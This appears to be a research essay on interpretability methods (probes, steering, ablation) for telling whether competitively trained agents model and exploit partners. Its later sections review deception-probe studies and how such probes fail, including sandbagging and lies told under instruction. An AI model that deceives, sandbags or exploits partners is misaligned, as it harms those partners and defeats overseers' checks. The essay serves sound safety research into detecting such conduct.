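Probing studies of agents trained by competition are still uncommon. A recent one, *IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026), trained a network to play Indian rummy, in which players collect combinations of cards and see what the opponent discards. A linear probe could read information about the opponent's hidden hand from the network. Card counting is the right baseline for this result because it gives part of the same information: a card on the table can't be in the opponent's hand.

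The network may have learned to model its opponent before it competed, when it imitated games played by a program that explicitly tracks the opponent's draws and discards. Probing the network right after imitation would show how much the later training added. This later training used only weak, fixed opponents, so it wasn't self-play as defined here. The finished network still won 53.9% of its games against the program it had imitated.

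These probes all stayed within a single game, so they can't show general opponent modelling.

### What language models know about their opponents

Language models can represent what somebody believes separately from what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the model Mistral-7B short stories, including one about a barista, Noor, who fills a jug with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They probed the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Linear probes on some heads in the middle layers predicted with more than 80% accuracy whether the main character believed a given statement.

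Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, carried out similar tests in games with three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used the models as released, without competitive training. The games were:

| Game | What the probes had to read |
|---|---|
| Repeated two-player games with two options and random payoffs | How often the opponent chooses each option, which of two described types it is, or the equilibrium strategies |
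| Three-player poker with cards numbered 1 to 20 | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon, in which four players give clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know | The word, or which player doesn't know it |

The researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it chose an action, and separately asked it to state its belief. In four of the five main comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the stated belief. The exception was the secret word, for which they had no trained probe and instead compared the activations with the model's own representations of the possible words. Asking an agent what it thinks of its partner is therefore a poor substitute for a probe, though a difference between its answer and the probe's result doesn't mean the agent is hiding anything.

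Sobotka and colleagues ran the raw-observation control on Llama in the repeated games. A linear predictor given the payoffs and past moves nearly matched the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task that requires little more than counting the opponent's moves. The same predictor did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, while the probe did clearly better. Llama had therefore combined the observations in a way that a linear predictor could not. An untrained network would be a useful further control, because its random layers also combine observations nonlinearly.

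The probes became less accurate as the opponent's type became harder to infer. With the larger models, they identified the type more than 75% of the time when the two types chose the options at different rates. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds. It was sometimes close to chance when the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play. Yet in that condition, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the opponent's type. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the agent can't exploit an opponent.

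In the early rounds of the repeated games, the models' internal beliefs changed roughly as the evidence warranted. By round 10, the correlation between actual and warranted changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. A tester who records activations only at the start of a game may therefore overestimate how well the agent tracks its partner later.

### Knowing an opponent's weakness without using it

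The models often failed to act on what they had worked out. In about 95% of the repeated games, a player who always chose the best option given the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did. Llama's play was only 34.4% of the way from random choice to perfect play. One reason was a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave the best option a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

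The 95% figure may not hold for more capable agents. GPT-5.4 mini's activations aren't public, so Sobotka and colleagues used its stated beliefs instead. Acting on those beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two options and in 28.1% of games with three.

*Position* (2024) describes this as the difference between literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do) and functional theory of mind (acting well given what it will do). Competitive training could improve either. If the probe's accuracy stays the same after training but the agent uses more of the information the probe detects, training has taught it to use information it already had. A comparison agent may also fail to exploit a gullible partner because it doesn't use the information it has, and the tester shouldn't mistake this for restraint.

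### The same knowledge can help or harm

An agent can use an opponent model to help others or to exploit them, and the same is true of the skill at reading partners that Hanabi requires. Designers already build similar models for both purposes. *StratFormer* (2026) trains part of a network to predict an opponent's next action so that the agent can exploit that opponent in games with hidden information. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to predict a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion in Overcooked, so that the agent can adapt to that partner.

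A single model of another agent can help with both collaboration and competition. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), a learner altered another agent's surroundings to see how it would react, and was rewarded only for provoking new behaviour. The resulting model improved the learner's performance in both settings. The Capture the Flag agents also had a neuron that was active only when a teammate held the flag, which is useful information for protecting the teammate.

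A league-trained agent and its cooperative twin could both model their opponents, so general opponent modelling is evidence only of capability. A difference in what the two agents represent about the same partner would be more suggestive of exploitation. For instance, the league-trained agent's activations might show whether the partner could retaliate but not what it wanted. Even that has an innocent explanation, since what other players wanted may never have mattered in the league.

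### Changing what the agent believes

The agent's model of its opponent can still help testers distinguish best-response skill from a disposition to take. With a partner that never retaliates, the tester can alter the agent's activations so that it expects retaliation. A skilled agent should then begin to share, while one disposed to take from everyone should keep taking.

The usual way to do this is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations as the network runs:

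h′ = h + αu

Here u is a direction of length 1 and α sets how far h moves along it. If h is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 2, then h′ is (5, 4). Sobotka and colleagues took their directions from the probes' weights. They then compared the altered play with a target, which was how the model played when the belief was true. In the repeated games, steering moved play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. It had no clear effect in The Chameleon, or on gpt-oss in poker.

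If steering doesn't change the agent's behavior, the steering may have failed, so the tester should also put the same information in the prompt, such as a warning that the partner punishes unfair claims. Sobotka and colleagues found that models responded more strongly to beliefs written in the prompt than to the same beliefs held internally. If the agent starts sharing when it reads the warning but not when the tester steers it, it does respond to the threat of retaliation, and the steering was too weak or used the wrong direction.

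A push in any direction might disturb a network, so steering also needs a control with random directions. Zhu and colleagues included one when they steered Mistral-7B towards the view that a character's belief differs from the facts. These are the shares of questions about the character's beliefs that it answered correctly:

| Steering | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions correct |
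|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards a belief that differs from the facts | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random direction changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on the specific direction rather than on the disturbance itself. The original direction also helped with other kinds of questions. The share of questions the model answered correctly in both versions rose from 26% to 33% when it had to predict a character's action, and from 16% to 22% when it had to infer a belief from an action.

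On another model, DeepSeek-7B, the steering mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Correct answers about characters who didn't see the change rose from 47% to 74%, but correct answers about characters who did see it fell from 73% to 63%. The share with both correct rose only from 37% to 38%, and random steering did slightly better, at 40%. A tester who steers an agent to expect retaliation needs a similar check with partners that do retaliate, to see whether the agent's judgement has changed or it has just become more cautious with everyone.

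### Probes for deception

To get closer to measuring a disposition, the tester needs to read what the agent is doing to its partner as well as what it knows. Deception is the most similar behaviour that has been studied extensively with probes, but those probes can score almost perfectly without detecting deception at all.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small language model's lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUC of 1.0 on its lies about another, such as science. But the prompts for all the subjects followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) shows that a similar error can occur. Models were told to deceive, but they may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive. For the larger model, with 27 billion parameters,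 the AUC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had answered correctly, which shows that the probe was detecting the instruction to deceive.

A probe for exploitation could easily detect the agent's instructions instead. If the agent is told to win at any cost in half of the probe's training games and to be fair in the other half, the probe can succeed by telling the two instructions apart. Exploitative and non-exploitative examples should come from the same prompts and be labeled by the partner's actual loss.

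A change of setting is a harder test for a probe than a change of subject. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers in role-playing scenarios, then tested it in three other settings. The AUC was 0.874 when the model confirmed earlier statements about insider trading, 0.706 for its initial reports about the trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. Probes trained directly on the three settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's internal states contained the information needed to detect deception, but the role-playing probe relied on the wrong part of it.

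To find the right part, Yoo and Skapars broke the activations down into the 100 directions along which they varied most. They then trained probes on a few of those directions at a time, still using only the role-playing data:

| Test setting | All activations | 19 directions chosen by a language model | Directions chosen using labelled test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
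| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model received only role-playing examples and chose the directions that seemed to reflect a general contrast instead of surface features. This worked well for the reports but much less well for sandbagging. The last column is only an upper limit, because a tester looking for exploitation in a new setting wouldn't have the answers. Yoo and Skapars also didn't check whether the chosen directions affect what the model does.

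### A probe that fell from 0.683 to 0.516

A probe can fail on new prompts even when the setting stays much the same. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) trained a probe to predict whether answers about French cooking from the small language model Gemma 4 E2B were correct, using the model's final layer at the end of each answer. On 100 answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.683 in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a probe to most of the data and tests it on the rest. On answers to 193 fresh prompts, the AUC fell to 0.516, about the same as guessing.

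The new prompts were meant to be of the same kind, but the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5%, so they were evidently harder. The samples were also small, and the second AUC had a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The probe may have kept a little of its accuracy, but not enough to be useful.

The paper is about dispositions, but the probe in this result measured factual correctness. Sadasivan also fitted probes for four dispositions: expressing doubt appropriately, explaining clearly, checking one's own work and being thorough. Their AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.52 on the fresh prompts, but they had hardly worked on the original prompts either, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.60. It is therefore more likely that the probes never detected the dispositions than that they detected them and failed to transfer. Sadasivan suggests that three AUCs below 0.5, including one for factual accuracy,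 came from features such as topic or length, but they were close enough to 0.5 that they could also be due to chance.

Altering the model worked no better. Sadasivan ranked the attention heads by how differently they behaved in correct and incorrect answers, then tried to change a disposition by weakening the top ones. Sadasivan made five attempts on two models, and none changed the disposition as intended without harming the content. One seemed to work at first, but the effect disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the attempt with another random seed.

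An earlier part of the project shows the risk of judging dispositions by style. Sadasivan trained a small model on examples of careful, self-critical answers, and its coding score seemed to rise by 15.3 points. When both versions had enough room to finish their answers, the trained model scored 8 points lower than the original. It had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it recovered from its mistakes after a correction 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. A negotiator could also learn to talk tough while dividing the tokens fairly, and a probe or judge that relied on its wording would classify it as exploitative.

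These results don't rule out readable dispositions in larger models. Sadasivan used models of up to about 2.3 billion parameters and tested the probes only on cooking. Reading activations at the end of the answer may also have been a poor choice, since Yoo and Skapars averaged them over the whole answer. Averaging the last four layers raised Sadasivan's AUC on the fresh prompts to 0.557.

The sequence of checks is worth copying in any case. After cross-validation, Sadasivan tried new prompts, every disposition of interest, several layers and a second model. A probe for exploitation also needs testing with new partners and in new games.

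### Finding and removing a direction for exploitation

The experiment that would come closest to testing for a disposition has four stages. The tester begins with several mixed-motive games that offer different ways to exploit a partner, such as overclaiming tokens, overcharging a buyer or using up a shared budget. For each game, the tester separately averages the agent's activations over rounds in which it exploited its partner and rounds in which it didn't, using the same prompts for both. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in activation space. If the tester used only one game, this direction might represent only that the agent is about to claim a large number.

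The tester next checks whether the direction separates exploitative from fair rounds in games that weren't used to find it. If it does, the tester compares its activity in the competitive agent and the comparison agents on tasks where everyone shares the payoff. High activity there doesn't prove ill will, because the direction might represent "this is a contest" or "this partner is gullible". It might also be active when the agent detects that somebody is exploiting it, so the tester should include games in which the partner exploits the agent.

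The last stage is to remove the direction and see whether the agent's conduct changes. This is called ablation:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The tester then measures co-player loss again in the original games, new games and ordinary tasks. The tester also runs a coordination benchmark and counts invalid moves to check whether the network still works properly.

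| Effect of ablation | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Co-player loss falls only in the games used to find the direction | The direction belongs to a context-bound strategy |
| Co-player loss falls in all kinds of task, and coordination stays good | The direction contributes to a transferable disposition |
| Co-player loss falls, but coordination gets worse | The ablation removed the opponent model or damaged the network |
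| Nothing changes | The direction only accompanies exploitation, or the network has other ways to produce it |

If the agent already behaves well in cooperative tasks, ablation has no exploitation to reduce. The tester could steer along the direction instead, but a strong enough push might make even the cooperative twin take from its partners. This would show that the network can produce the behaviour, not that it tends to. Comparing how large a push each agent needs would be more informative, provided the pushes are measured against the normal variation in that agent's activations.

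Researchers should also repeat the whole search with new prompts and other training seeds, because the first result may not hold up, as happened in the cooperative-override study.

OpenAI traced emergent misalignment partly to "persona" features inside its models, which is some precedent for a single internal variable that drives misconduct across unrelated tasks. Those models had learned from bad answers, not from opponents. Researchers could test whether competition produces something similar by running the four stages on copies of the agent saved before, during and after league training. If the direction comes from competition, its effect on co-player loss should be weak or absent in the earliest copy and increase in later ones.
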